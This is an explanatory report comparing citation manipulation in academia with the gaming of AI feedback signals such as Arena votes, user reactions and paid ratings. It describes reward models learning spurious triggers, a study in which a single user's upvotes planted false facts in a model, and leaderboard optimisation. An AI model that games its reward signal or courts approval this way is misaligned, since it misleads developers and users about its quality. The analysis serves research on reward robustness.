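If those wrong labels are random, they will have little effect on the judge's training. With 2% of labels wrong, picking the better paper earns an average reward of 0.98 and picking the worse one earns 0.02. The advantage of judging well falls from 1 to 0.96, so the judge still learns to pick the better paper, only a little more slowly. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses noisy rewards in a similar way, subtracting the rates of both kinds of error from 1 to measure how much signal remains. If 50% of labels were wrong, there would be no signal left to learn from.

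Experiments on other tasks broadly support this. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of training with faulty automatic rewards, mostly in mathematics and programming. In one study, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and the model's score on a mathematics test still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. Another model's training collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were wrong, so tolerance varies, but both error rates are far above 2%.

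*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) provides contrary evidence. Models trained with wrong labels performed well below those trained on clean data, and five variants of the training method failed to help. According to Gupta and Joshi, the wrong labels in that work were the model's own mistaken answers. These errors were not random, because the model already found them plausible.

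Errors with a pattern are more dangerous because a model can learn the pattern. Suppose all the inflated papers in the illustration come from one citation ring and use the same distinctive phrase in their abstracts. They should win 40% of their pairs on merit, but traded citations raise their share of wins to 80%. A judge that always chose the paper with the phrase would earn 0.8 on those pairs, while one that always chose the better paper would earn only 0.6, because 40% of the labels are wrong. Training therefore favours the judge that looks for the phrase.

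In this example only 1.6% of all labels are wrong (40% of the 4%), fewer than in the random case, yet the judge learns something false. More data from the same source would only reinforce the error. Gupta and Joshi also conclude from their survey that the kind of error matters more than how common it is. They describe an experiment on arithmetic problems in which the checker wrongly approved answers that contained the word "python". Accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it, so a weak pattern may do little harm.

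Once the judge prefers such a phrase, ideas that include it will win more comparisons, and training will make the idea-writer produce it more often. A feature found in 4% of the judge's training pairs could end up in nearly every idea. The penalty for moving away from the starting model would not prevent this, because Tong and colleagues set its strength, β, at 0.001 for the idea-writer. Making an answer a hundred times more likely would add a penalty of about 0.005, while beating one more of seven rivals would raise the reward by 0.14.

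### Would inflated papers look alike?

Whether the judge learns to favor papers with manipulated citations depends on how the authors got those citations. Coerced citations to an editor's journal should be almost random noise to the judge, because its input doesn't include where a paper appeared. A citation ring in a narrow specialty is easier to learn, because its members' titles and abstracts share a vocabulary that other papers in the same broad category lack.

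Paper mills, businesses that fabricate research papers and sell authorship, may leave the clearest pattern. In *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026) trained a model to tell retracted mill papers from presumed genuine ones. It was right 91% of the time using only titles and abstracts, much the same text that the citation judge reads. They note that mills often cite their own papers, possibly as a service to clients who pay for citations. If so, the wording that marks a mill paper could also predict extra citations.

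This route is plausible but undemonstrated. The comparison papers came largely from leading journals and from Nordic and Taiwanese institutions, so the model may have partly learned differences in origin or prestige. Scancar and colleagues also studied cancer research, and paper mills may be much less active in the physics that dominates the judge's training data.

The judge already uses features other than merit. When it compared Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 with a paper about a tool for extracting information from documents, it chose the Google report, and its stated reasons included "brand power". The answer was correct, and the citations were presumably honest. But the reward measures only whether the judge picked the paper with more citations, so it would have trained the judge to rely on a citation ring's vocabulary in the same way.

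Ordinary testing would not reveal the problem. The answers in the citation tests come from the same kind of record as the training data, so a judge that had learned to recognise a citation ring would score higher. Tests that mix citations with other measures have a milder version of this weakness. *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides "gold-standard" scores for judging how well AI models assess research. Citations make up 29.5% of each score, and the journal's standing makes up another 15.3%, mostly from its impact factor. Successfully manipulating citation counts or impact factors would therefore change the answers treated as correct. The conference reviewers' scores avoid this, but an overall gain on 611 pairs is weak evidence about a fault that might affect a few per cent of papers.

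### What the researchers concede and what nobody has tested

Tong and colleagues call citations an imperfect form of community feedback because some important papers go unnoticed for years. They also say that their subject categories are coarse and that their controls cannot remove every bias. In their view, systems trained this way should assist human judgement, not replace it, and they warn that people could use a model that writes ideas to produce weak ones in bulk or to help with academic misconduct. They do not list coerced or traded citations among the limitations.

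Rasool and colleagues come closer, listing self-citation as one reason citations are a noisy measure and warning that misuse of ReviewGuard could encourage "citation-chasing". If editors began to rely on such a tool, authors would have another reason to inflate their citation counts, and the next version would train on those inflated counts.

Neither team tested its model on papers known to have manipulated citations, and nobody else appears to have published such a test. The nearest evidence concerns retracted papers. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) tested three models on 161 high-profile retractions, and each classified the article as not retracted at least 82% of the time, often on the grounds that the title and abstract gave no sign of a retraction. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) describes an earlier study by Thelwall and colleagues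 in which ChatGPT wrote 6,510 quality reports on 217 retracted or otherwise doubtful papers and never mentioned the problem. These were general-purpose models, and a retraction is not the same as an inflated citation count. But a model that judges papers only by their titles and abstracts is just as unlikely to detect how a paper got its citations.

Researchers could test this directly without any real fraud. They could add invented citations to training papers that share a chosen phrase, retrain the judge, and see whether it then prefers papers with that phrase over otherwise equal ones. Repeating the test with the same number of citations added to random papers would show how much of the harm depends on which papers receive them.

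## The view that AI preference data are unlike citations

The prediction that people will game any rewarded count and the attempt to train AI on citations both take scholars as their example, and scholars may be a poor guide to people who vote on chatbots. A citing author has a name, a career, and papers that others might cite in return, while a visitor to Arena usually has nothing at stake. On this view, the history of citations is evidence about colleagues judging one another in public, which is a different activity from strangers choosing between two unlabelled answers.

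Arena's operators come closest to holding this view, although they defend voting in general and don't discuss citations.

### What blind and random pairing prevents

When an editor asks an author to cite a journal, the author knows who will benefit from the favour, but voters on Arena see only "Model A" and "Model B". The site also discards conversations that mention the name of a model or its maker, according to the operators' own account, *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). Arena draws a new pair after every vote, even within the same chat, so learning the names afterwards does not help with the next vote.

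Suppose model X would win 60% of honest votes against a rival, a lead of about 70 rating points, but one voter in ten wants X to win whatever it writes. If these voters can't tell which answer came from X and have to guess, X's share falls to 59% and its lead to about 63 points. If they can recognise X every time, its share rises to 64% and its lead to about 100 points. Blind voting therefore turns favouritism into random error, but only while voters cannot identify the models. Min and colleagues showed that identification is sometimes possible by training software to recognise models from their answers.

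The site also chooses which two models a voter compares in each battle. If it drew evenly from 190 models, a supporter would see their favourite once in every 95 battles, on average, whereas a scholar can cite a friend in every paper. The actual draw is less even, as the site may show new and leading models more often, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), its policy as of April. It reweights the votes so that this does not bias the scores, but the models most worth helping may also be the ones voters see most often.

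A model cannot return a vote as a cited author can return a citation, and few voters may stay long enough to build the relationships that sustain a citation cartel. By January 2024 the site had about 243,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each, though a few users could have voted much more often.

### Do voters with nothing at stake judge well?

Chiang and colleagues compared visitors' votes with experts' judgements of the same battles. Visitors agreed with experts 72% to 83% of the time, and experts agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time. By that test, ordinary voters are not much worse than experts. Surge AI, a company that sells paid human ratings, later reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them, but its own reviewers judged the votes, and it has a commercial interest in finding volunteers unreliable. Surge's complaint is that voters are misled by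 answers that look impressive, which is a different problem from corruption.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) provide better evidence for the voting method in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*. They studied 1.26 million blind votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models whose versions never changed. Visitors could also vote that both answers were bad. For the same pair of models, the share who did so rose by 1.7 percentage points a month, apparently because voters had grown used to better AI. In 2024, however, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend.

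People's standards can therefore rise without changing which of two answers they prefer. This is a reason to trust Arena's votes more than thumbs-up buttons and hearts, which involve no comparison. But the data end before Arena had investors or paying customers, so they can't show whether the comparisons stayed as stable after more money came to depend on them.

### Paid raters, and signals that a developer can drop

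A developer knows who its paid annotators are and can ask several of them to compare the same two answers. If careful raters usually agree about 80% of the time, one who agrees with colleagues only 55% of the time will stand out. Nobody can check a reference list this way, because no two scholars write the same paper. Annotators also receive the same pay whichever answer wins, and a rival who wanted to bribe them would first have to find them.

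Paid annotators have a different weakness, because they apply standards that a company's researchers wrote and ordinary users may want something else. Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) made this argument in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* for training a model partly on the hearts that users gave the company's chatbot. About one message in a thousand received a heart, often in conversations about companionship, recommendations or personal writing, and some of the feedback was adversarial.

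Meta's experiment is also a good example of how much control a developer has. The team combined three rewards, two of them from paid annotators' judgements:

Weights in training = 0.7 for helpfulness, 0.3 for safety, and 0, 0.1 or 0.3 for predicted hearts

Users rarely give a heart to a refusal, even when the chatbot is right to refuse. The team tried to filter out examples that taught this pattern, but filtering helped little, so they kept the examples and relied on the safety reward to counteract their effect. If the hearts had proved worthless, the team could have removed them from the next round of training by setting their weight to 0.

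A developer can discard a badly trained model and go back to the previous one. A university system can't drop citations as easily, because its staff have spent years building the records that its rules require, and those who won promotion with inflated counts will keep their posts.

It is less clear whether a company will want to stop using a flawed feedback signal. Han and colleagues found that when the share of a new user's messages that earned a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. A company has a commercial reason to keep a signal like that even if it has doubts about it, and it also has to notice that something is wrong.

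*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) disputes three other reasons developers have had to consider user feedback safe. Thousands of honest users should outweigh one dishonest one, training on preferences was expected to change a model's tone more than its knowledge, and users can rate the model's answers but can't write them. In the paper's experiments, a single user's upvotes were enough to plant false facts in a small model.

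### How Arena's operators answered their critics

In April 2025, Singh and colleagues accused Chatbot Arena of letting a few large companies test many private versions of a model and publish only the best score. They also said these companies received far more of the site's data than others did.

In a statement quoted by The Decoder, LMArena's operators replied that the rankings "reflect millions of fresh, real human preferences" and that if private testing helps models suit those preferences, "that's a positive thing". They denied treating anyone unfairly, arguing that a company that submits more tests has simply made a different choice about "how to use and value human preferences", as quoted in Live Science's *AI benchmarking platform is helping top companies rig their model performances*. Elsewhere LMArena describes preferences as subjective, diverse and complex, and concludes that everyone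 should be able to contribute.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes the critics' estimate that private testing could add 100 points or more to a score. The critics had argued that a company that picks the best of many results is partly picking the luckiest. LMArena replied that the estimate came from a simulation with an arbitrary spread of scores. By its own analysis, the gain was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes and would shrink towards zero as new visitors voted, so any lasting gain had to come from a better model. LMArena also said that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that since January 2025 it had tested nine for Cohere, the company that led the criticism, which was two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI.

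The point about fresh votes is a good one. A lucky score on Arena will fade as more people vote, while a coerced citation normally stays in the count. But 11 points can matter in the meantime. According to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026), 11 points separated first place from second on November 24, 2026. The operators agreed to mark some scores as provisional until the site had collected 2,000 more votes after the model's release. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, applies a similar label to any model that was tested anonymously before its release.

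The claim that lasting gains must come from a better model is harder to accept, because it assumes that whatever voters prefer is better. Meta had tested this assumption a few weeks earlier by entering a version of its Llama 4 model customised to please people. Arena published more than 2,000 of the battles, added the public version and changed its rules. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. It did not object to optimising for votes, and could hardly have done so under its own principles. The public version scored much lower, so a good part of the customised model's success came from something that the released model lacked.

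### Differences that make AI feedback easier to game

Blind voting hides the models' names from voters, but the voters are anonymous too. An employee can therefore vote for the company's own model without being identified, whereas a scholar's self-citation carries the scholar's name. The voter identifiers that Chen and colleagues used come from network addresses, so one person with several connections can look like several voters. The site does have defences, including limits on voting speed and checks for bots, which *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) describes.

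False votes also take little effort. They don't require the preparation of a citation ring, which has to write papers and get them published before it can trade references, although each paper can then hold dozens. Outsiders also have less chance of catching false votes, because Arena releases only a fraction of its votes and companies rarely publish their users' reactions.

Voters can now also profit from which model wins. Kalshi and Polymarket, two sites where people bet on future events, run monthly markets that pay out according to which model or company leads Arena's text ranking. DeFi Rate, which covers the betting industry, puts the volume of Polymarket's market at $36.3 million in December 2025, but only $4.2 million in October 2026. Raab (2025) describes a day trader who made $10,000 in a few hours by betting against OpenAI's GPT-5 after noticing that other people were misreading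 a ranking site. That trader didn't change the ranking, but anyone with a similar bet on Arena has a financial reason to vote dishonestly. Because each Kalshi contract names one model, even the order of two Google models can decide who gets paid.

The most important difference may be that developers can retrain a chatbot on the approval it received, whereas a published paper doesn't change to attract more citations. Han and colleagues needed one to two days on 256 specialised chips for a round of training with about 10,000 steps. Each step used 128 examples, and the model wrote four candidate answers for each prompt, which implies several million scored answers. Scholars took years to learn which references would help them, but a model can learn what wins approval within days. Training will reinforce a trick as readily as a real improvement, and this can happen even if the voters and users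 are honest and have no motive to cheat.

| | Citations | Arena votes | User reactions | Paid annotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who endorses | Named authors | Anonymous visitors | People using the chatbot for their own tasks | Hired raters following guidelines |
| What it costs | One line, but in a published paper | A few seconds | One tap | The developer pays for each judgement |
| Who gains | The cited author and journal, and sometimes the citing author | The model's developer, and anyone who has bet on it | The developer, if users stay | The developer; the rater's pay does not depend on the winner |
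| Can it be returned? | Yes, with a citation | Not by the model, though people behind it could pay voters | Not as a favour, but later models may give users more of what they rewarded | Not by the model |
| Is it public? | Yes | The ranking is, but only some of the votes | Rarely | Rarely |
| How fast it feeds back | Over years; the JIF appears annually | After about 1,000 votes for a new model | In the next round of training, which can take days | In the next round of training |
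| Who polices it | Editors, publishers and Clarivate | Arena | The developer | The developer |

Paid annotation is the least like citations, and the precedent is probably least useful there. Arena's votes are a mixed case. Its rules make it hard to do a favour for a particular model, which works well against abuses that depend on personal relationships but much less well against someone who can recognise the models and cast many votes alone.

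### Where the three views disagree

The disagreement comes down to six questions that evidence can help to answer.

1. **Can anyone demand endorsements?** Editors could demand citations because authors needed to publish. Anonymous voters don't depend on anyone in this way, but some of the people who give feedback may have an employer or a customer to please.
2. **Can endorsers trade favours?** Blind pairing should make this difficult, unless voters can organise outside the site and recognise the models they have agreed to help.
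3. **How many false endorsements does it take to change a result?** Those who train AI on citations expect honest judgements to outnumber the false ones. This is less reassuring if a small number of well-chosen votes can move a model up the ranking.
4. **Does the signal degrade when everyone keeps to the rules?** Arena's operators welcome models that are optimised for people's preferences. Goodhart's law predicts that the votes will then become a worse guide to quality, even if every voter is honest.
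5. **Can manipulation be detected from the record?** Citations are signed and public. Votes are neither, although the site's operators can see much more than they publish.
6. **Do penalties and new counting rules work?** Campbell's comparison of the census with the vote count suggests that safeguards struggle when the stakes are high. AI developers can change their rules, or stop using a signal, much faster than universities can.

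## Can anyone demand endorsements? Coerced citation and its counterparts

Editors can demand citations because they control something authors need. Early in management researcher Eric Fong's career, two reputable journals asked him to add references to their own papers for no reason he could see. He needed publications to get tenure, so he complied. The University of Alabama in Huntsville, where Fong taught, reports that he decided to study the practice once he had tenure. His colleague Allen Wilhite had never heard of it in twenty years of publishing.

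Adding a reference takes an author minutes. If the paper represents a year's work and refusing adds even a 1% risk of rejection, the expected loss from refusing is more than three days' work. Even an author who suspects that the editor is bluffing gains almost nothing by testing the threat.

The request also looks like ordinary advice, because editors and reviewers are supposed to point out missing references. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) notes that many review criteria have no right answer to check against, which makes self-interest hard to tell from honest disagreement. The wording can be very polite. Rice (2012) quotes an editor of the journal *Leukemia* who told an author whose paper was about to be accepted that only one of its 42 references was to *Leukemia*, and wrote "we kindly ask you to add" more.

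### A strict test for coercion

Wilhite and Fong published their first survey in *Science* in 2012. Their strict definition of coercion, quoted in *Coercive Self-Citation* (2012) on the Controversies blog, is the one used for Chorus and Waltman's list of accused journals. A request is coercive if the editor identifies no gap in the references, names no specific work and asks only for citations to the editor's own journal. The *Leukemia* letter meets this definition, but some clear abuses do not. COPE, the Committee on Publication Ethics, considered a case in which an editor-in-chief asked an author to cite two papers from the journal that had little to do with the manuscript. The request would not count as coercive under the definition because the editor named the papers, yet COPE's forum judged the practice unethical. A transport researcher commenting on a post at The Scholarly Kitchen,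 a publishing blog, described an editor who sent lists of his own papers and books and kept asking for more references after accepting the article.

An editor can also pressure authors to cite the journal without asking them to. Another reader of the blog posted a rejection letter saying that the paper seemed to belong in a different journal, and that its lack of references to the editor's journal confirmed this. The editor may have meant it sincerely, but an author who receives such a letter learns to cite the journal next time.

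### Whom editors ask

According to Zielinska, Wilhite and Fong sent the 2012 survey to 54,000 researchers in business and the social sciences, and 6,672 (about 12%) replied. The Conversation reports that 40% knew of coercive citation and that half of those had experienced it. Respondents accused 175 of the 832 journals in the study, naming one 49 times.

Wilhite and Fong had predicted that editors would target people with little power to object and papers with few authors, since every extra author is another witness. The answers supported both predictions. Only 7% of respondents said they would refuse a coercive request, and assistant professors were 5.5 percentage points more likely to give in than their seniors. These figures reflect what people said they would do, but at least one known case suggests that authors do comply. An editor at the *Journal of Theoretical Biology* asked for an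 average of 35 extra citations per paper, 90% of them to his own work, and authors complied remarkably often.

Fong and Wilhite extended the survey to 18 disciplines, including medicine, engineering and the natural sciences, for their 2017 paper. Of about 12,000 respondents, 14.1% reported that an editor had coerced them. The paper reuses some data from the first survey, so it is not a fully independent check. With other characteristics held constant, the odds of coercion were about 40% higher for an assistant professor than for a full professor, and each additional co-author lowered the odds by about 9%.

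Two of Fong and Wilhite's predictions failed. They expected editors to target women more often, but men had slightly higher odds of being coerced. They also expected more coercion at lower-ranked journals, since a few citations can lift these journals several places, but respondents were more likely to name highly ranked ones. They can't tell whether editors at good journals are more tempted to coerce or whether past coercion helped these journals rank highly.

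The differences between disciplines were much larger than those between ranks. The odds of coercion were almost four times the average in marketing, but only a fifth of the average in mathematics. Sociologists, psychologists and political scientists also reported less coercion than average, although their careers depend heavily on publications. Fong and Wilhite conclude that editors in these fields have largely resisted the temptation to coerce authors. An editor's power over authors is therefore a poor guide to how often editors abuse it, and the same caution should apply to inferring abuse from anyone's power over the people who rate AI.

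### What the surveys can and cannot show

About 10.5% of the 110,000 people Fong and Wilhite contacted replied, and researchers angry about coercion may have been more likely to answer. On the extreme assumption that nobody who ignored the survey had ever been coerced, the true rate would be about 1.5%, not 14.1%. Fong and Wilhite checked for this bias and found almost no relationship between a discipline's level of manipulation and its response rate. That is somewhat reassuring, but comparing disciplines could miss the same bias within each of them. Full professors, who report less coercion, were over-represented among the respondents, which would make the estimate too low.

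The survey also relied on authors to say whether an editor had requested citations "for reasons that were not based on content", and an author whose reference list had gaps may not be the best judge of that.

Accusations against particular journals are shakier still. In the discussion at The Scholarly Kitchen, an employee of the Academy of Management, whose journals appeared on the 2012 list, objected that people recalling the previous five years could misremember what an editor had written, and wanted to see emails. Another reader counted 52 journals that only one respondent had named. The post's author conceded that single accusations might be mistakes but thought something suspicious was going on where many authors had independently named the same journal, which seems the right way to read the list.

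The comparison between junior and senior academics is probably more reliable than the overall rate. Response bias could produce the difference between them only if coerced assistant professors were more eager to reply than coerced full professors. That is possible, but it requires more than a general tendency for victims to answer surveys.

### Padding before anyone asks

Fong and Wilhite also asked whether authors submitting to a journal known for demanding citations would probably add some before submitting. More than 40% agreed, compared with 57% in the 2012 survey. In the later survey, 15% of respondents said they skewed the references in grant proposals towards high-impact journals, even when the papers were only marginally relevant.

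The odds of expressing greater willingness to pad a manuscript were about twice as high for assistant professors as for full professors. They were also 57% higher among people whom an editor had coerced, and 49% higher among those who only knew that coercion happened. Fong and Wilhite do not claim to know whether the willingness or the exposure to coercion came first, and people who say they would pad a reference list may not do it. But if the answers are honest, an editor who makes a few demands can also collect citations from many authors who never receive a demand. A survey about requests alone will miss those cases.

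### Reviewers who want to be cited

Reviewers have similar power, but authors usually don't know who they are. Of 220 researchers at the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences, 22.7% reported that a reviewer had asked for unnecessary references to the reviewer's own work. In *Cite-seeing and reviewing*, Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2023) point out that authors may wrongly assume that the papers a reviewer recommends are the reviewer's own.

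Adrian Barnett avoided this problem in *Are peer reviewers influenced by their work being cited?* by using 37,332 reviews from four journals that publish every review and every version of an article. He compared reviewers of the same article, so differences in quality between articles could not explain the results. The table shows the estimated chance that a reviewer would approve the article outright.

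| | First version | Later versions |
|---|---|---|
| Article does not cite the reviewer | 51% | 48% |
| Article cites the reviewer | 46% | 60% |
| Review does not cite the reviewer's own papers | 51% | 51% |
| Review cites the reviewer's own papers | 37% | 14% |

Reviewers tended to give better recommendations when a later version cited them, but not when the paper had cited them from the start. Reviewers who listed their own papers were much less likely to approve, especially in later rounds, although the true figure behind the 14% estimate could be anywhere from 1% to 30%. Barnett suggests reviewers may know that authors are more willing to compromise when publication is close. The editor of *Leukemia* also wrote just before acceptance.

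An innocent explanation is that a reviewer who finds gaps in an article will both withhold approval and suggest reading. This would explain why reviewers who recommended other people's papers were also less likely to approve. But those reviewers were more likely to reject the article outright, while reviewers who recommended their own papers were not, perhaps because they wanted to give the authors a chance to add the citation.

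Barnett then looked at 441 reviews in which the reviewer listed their own work and had not been cited in the article's first version. Of these reviewers, 92% approved the second version when it cited them, compared with 76% when it did not. This analysis was unplanned and did not match reviewers of the same article. Authors who added the reference may also have complied more with the reviewer's other requests and won approval for that reason. It seems that some reviewers treat a citation as a condition of approval but most do not, since three-quarters approved without one.

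Stelmakh and colleagues asked whether reviewers favour papers that cite them, even when nobody has demanded a citation. They studied 1,314 papers and 1,717 reviewers at two computer science conferences where authors and reviewers did not know one another's identities. They could not assign citations at random, so they adjusted for the quality of the paper, the reviewer's expertise and the possibility that an uncited reviewer had spotted a genuine omission.

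Citing a reviewer raised that reviewer's score by an estimated 0.23 points on a five-point scale at the smaller conference, and by up to 0.42 points on a six-point scale at the larger one. A full extra point from one reviewer moves a paper up the ranking by 11% on average, so 0.23 of a point would move it up about 2.5%. Padding a reference list in the hope of pleasing a reviewer therefore seems to bring a small advantage at these conferences. Barnett found no such advantage in first versions of papers, perhaps because his journals offer reviewers only three recommendations, which would hide a small change in opinion.

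### Power over paid annotators

Paid annotators are in most respects less like citing scholars than Arena's voters are, but they depend far more on the people who collect their judgements. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, combines a survey of 160 data workers in the United States with 15 interviews. The median wage was $15 an hour, a quarter of respondents relied on public assistance, and two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks. The sample is small and the union campaigns for these workers, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. But an annotator who is poorly paid and has to wait for tasks has good reason not to annoy whoever hands them out.

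Companies do use this power. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026) describes contractors who were fired for using AI to complete evaluation tasks. The rules also forbade the writing assistant Grammarly and software that detects AI text. The company was demanding that contractors submit their own honest judgements, which is the opposite of what a coercive editor wants.

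Other documented pressure affects how raters work. Android Authority reports that contractors were uneasy about a policy change that had them rate Gemini's answers on specialised subjects outside their expertise. Google replied that raters also give useful feedback on style and format, and that their ratings do not directly affect its algorithms. In the union's survey, more than half of the workers with a target time for each task felt it was often too short for accurate work. Raters under these conditions may have to guess, but nobody has told them which answer to favour.

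These cases do not show an employer telling raters to prefer an answer the raters thought was worse. But the public evidence is thin, and the people who would know may be afraid to talk. The union's report says workers risk breaching non-disclosure agreements if they speak up. Fortune (2025) covered a complaint in which a team leader among Google's AI raters alleged that his employer, the contractor GlobalLogic, restricted internal discussion after he circulated a survey about pay and conditions. Workers who can't safely discuss their wages are unlikely to report an improper instruction about ratings.

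Developers also have less reason than editors to demand false endorsements. A coerced citation raises the Journal Impact Factor (JIF) of the editor's journal, whereas a false preference in the training data makes the developer's own model worse. This protection is weaker when a company wants to advertise that people prefer its model to a rival's, because then a false preference would help. It also depends on the contractor that employs the raters sharing the developer's interests. A contractor that has to satisfy a client may care more about consistent ratings than correct ones.

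That could lead to something like padding. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an agreement rate of 63% for Anthropic's annotators, so even careful raters may often disagree. If raters believe they will lose work for disagreeing, their safest course is to choose the answer they expect a checker to choose, even if nobody demands it. The resulting errors would be harder to average out than ordinary carelessness, because many raters would be guessing at the same expected answer.

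### Employees, customers and requests for feedback

A company could ask its employees to vote for its model on Arena, and because it pays their salaries, it has at least as much leverage over them as an editor has over authors. But it would have trouble checking that they had obeyed. An editor can read the revised reference list, whereas Arena's votes are blind and anonymous, so an employee would first have to recognise the company's model, and a manager would need a screenshot to confirm the vote. This is an inference from Arena's rules, not from a known case. Threats might also be unnecessary, since employees who own shares in the company already have a reason to help it.

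Customers are harder to coerce, because the company needs their business more than they need its approval. But the company can choose when to ask them for feedback. Suppose users are happy with 90% of conversations in which they finish a task and 50% of the others, and the two kinds are equally common. A company that asked after every conversation would measure 70% satisfaction, while one that asked only after finished tasks would measure 90%, even though every user answered honestly and without pressure.

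ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better, and *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* assumes that these choices help train later reward models. Timing should matter less here than with a thumbs-up, because the user judges both answers in the same mood. The company still decides which kinds of conversation produce preference data, but this is selection rather than coercion because users who ignore the question lose nothing. A model that learns to ask for approval itself raises a different problem, since training may reward it for asking.

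### What would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be a survey of annotators modelled on the author surveys. Researchers could ask annotators whether anyone who controls their access to work has told them to prefer an answer for reasons unrelated to its quality, how often, and what they expected to happen if they refused. With a second question, modelled on the one about padding, researchers could ask whether annotators choose the answer they think a checker wants. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which is about psychological strain among annotators, also finds that direct evidence on people who rank AI answers is limited, and calls for audits of their working conditions.

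Such a survey would have to be large. If annotators experienced coercion as often as authors report it, a sample of 160 would contain about 22 cases. If the rate were 2%, the same sample would contain about three, too few to tell who is most at risk. Researchers would ideally draw names from contractors' staff lists, because people who respond to a union's appeal may have more grievances than most. They would also need the developers to promise not to enforce non-disclosure agreements against anyone who replied.

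An experiment could measure the pressure that annotators don't notice or won't admit to. A contractor could give the same pairs of answers to two randomly chosen groups and tell only one of them which answers came from the client's model. If that group preferred the client's answers more often, the difference would measure the client's influence but would not distinguish fear from loyalty. To isolate fear, the contractor could tell one group that they might lose work if they disagreed with other raters, and assure the other group that they would not. If the first group more often chose the answers that raters expect their colleagues to choose, they would be acting like authors who pad their references before anyone asks.

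## Can endorsers trade favours? Citation rings and coordinated voting

An editor who coerces authors needs something to withhold from them. People with no power over one another can trade citations instead, because the giver loses almost nothing and the recipient can gain a good deal. Journal editors lose especially little, since the references in a journal's papers to other journals don't affect its own Journal Impact Factor (JIF).

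### Why a ring pays

Suppose journals A, B and C each published 100 articles and reviews in the past two years and received 150 citations to those papers, so each has a JIF of 1.5. If A's editor publishes a review article that cites 40 of A's own recent papers, A's JIF rises to 1.9. But those 40 self-citations make up 21% of A's new total of 190, and self-citation is easy to check.

Each of the three editors could instead publish a review with 40 references, 20 to each of the other two journals. Every journal then gives and receives 40 citations and reaches the same 1.9, with no extra self-citations. The table compares this ring with some alternatives, counting only the added citations.

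| Arrangement | JIF of each journal | Added self-citations, as a share of the total | Largest added share from one other journal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No manipulation | 1.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Each journal cites itself 40 times | 1.9 | 21% | 0% |
| Three journals, 20 citations to each partner | 1.9 | 0% | 11% |
| Five journals, 10 citations to each partner | 1.9 | 0% | 5% |
| A cites B, B cites C, and C cites A, 40 times each | 1.9 | 0% | 21% |

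Self-interest is harder to spot in a larger ring because each partner contributes less. In the last arrangement, no two journals cite each other, so a search for mutual exchanges would miss it. *On Good and Bad Intentions behind Anomalous Citation Patterns among Journals* (Chakraborty, Pradhan and colleagues, 2018) therefore looked for chains and triangles of journals as well as mutual pairs.

A member might accept citations from the others and give none. If A's editor did so, A would still have a JIF of 1.9, while B and C would have 1.7. That would put A ahead of its partners if all three were in the same category. But references are public, so the other editors could see that A had cheated and leave it out the following year. A ring therefore works best among people who can check on one another and expect to keep working together.

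One-way stacking doesn't need this kind of trust. The donor journal may receive nothing, and the person who arranges the citations may have access to both journals. *Detecting anomalous citation groups in journal networks* (Kojaku, Livan and Masuda, 2020) notes that donors and recipients in known cases often shared a publisher or some editors. With bought citations, money replaces the returned favour, so the buyer and seller can be strangers.

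### From Franck's warning to *Cell Transplantation*

In his 1999 *Science* essay "Scientific Communication — A Vanity Fair?", Georg Franck, a theorist of the economics of attention, warned that journals and editors might form citation cartels. Phil Davis, a publishing consultant, documented a real case on The Scholarly Kitchen in 2012.

The JIF of the medical journal *Cell Transplantation* rose from 3.482 in 2006 to 6.204 in 2010. Two review articles in other journals accounted for most of the rise. One, in *Medical Science Monitor*, had 490 references, of which 445 were to *Cell Transplantation* items from 2008 and 2009, the two years that counted towards the 2010 JIF. The other, in *The Scientific World Journal*, had 124 references, 96 of them to *Cell Transplantation* items from the same two years. Davis calculated that without these 541 citations the JIF would have been 4.082.

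His figures imply that the JIF's denominator was only about 255 articles and reviews, since 541 ÷ 255 gives the difference of 2.12. If the larger review's 445 references were all to different items, at least 190 of those items were neither articles nor reviews, so they weren't counted in the denominator.

Three of the larger review's four authors sat on the editorial board of *Cell Transplantation*. *Medical Science Monitor* charged $1,100 to publish an article, so each useful citation cost about $2.50. One reader of Davis's post pointed out that the trick would do little for individual researchers, because it spread the citations over hundreds of papers.

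Commenters who defended *Medical Science Monitor* called it a victim. They said that two independent reviewers had recommended the article, that the journal had asked for nothing in return, and that its own JIF had barely changed. They also complained that Thomson Reuters, which then published the JIF, had never said how many references to one journal were too many.

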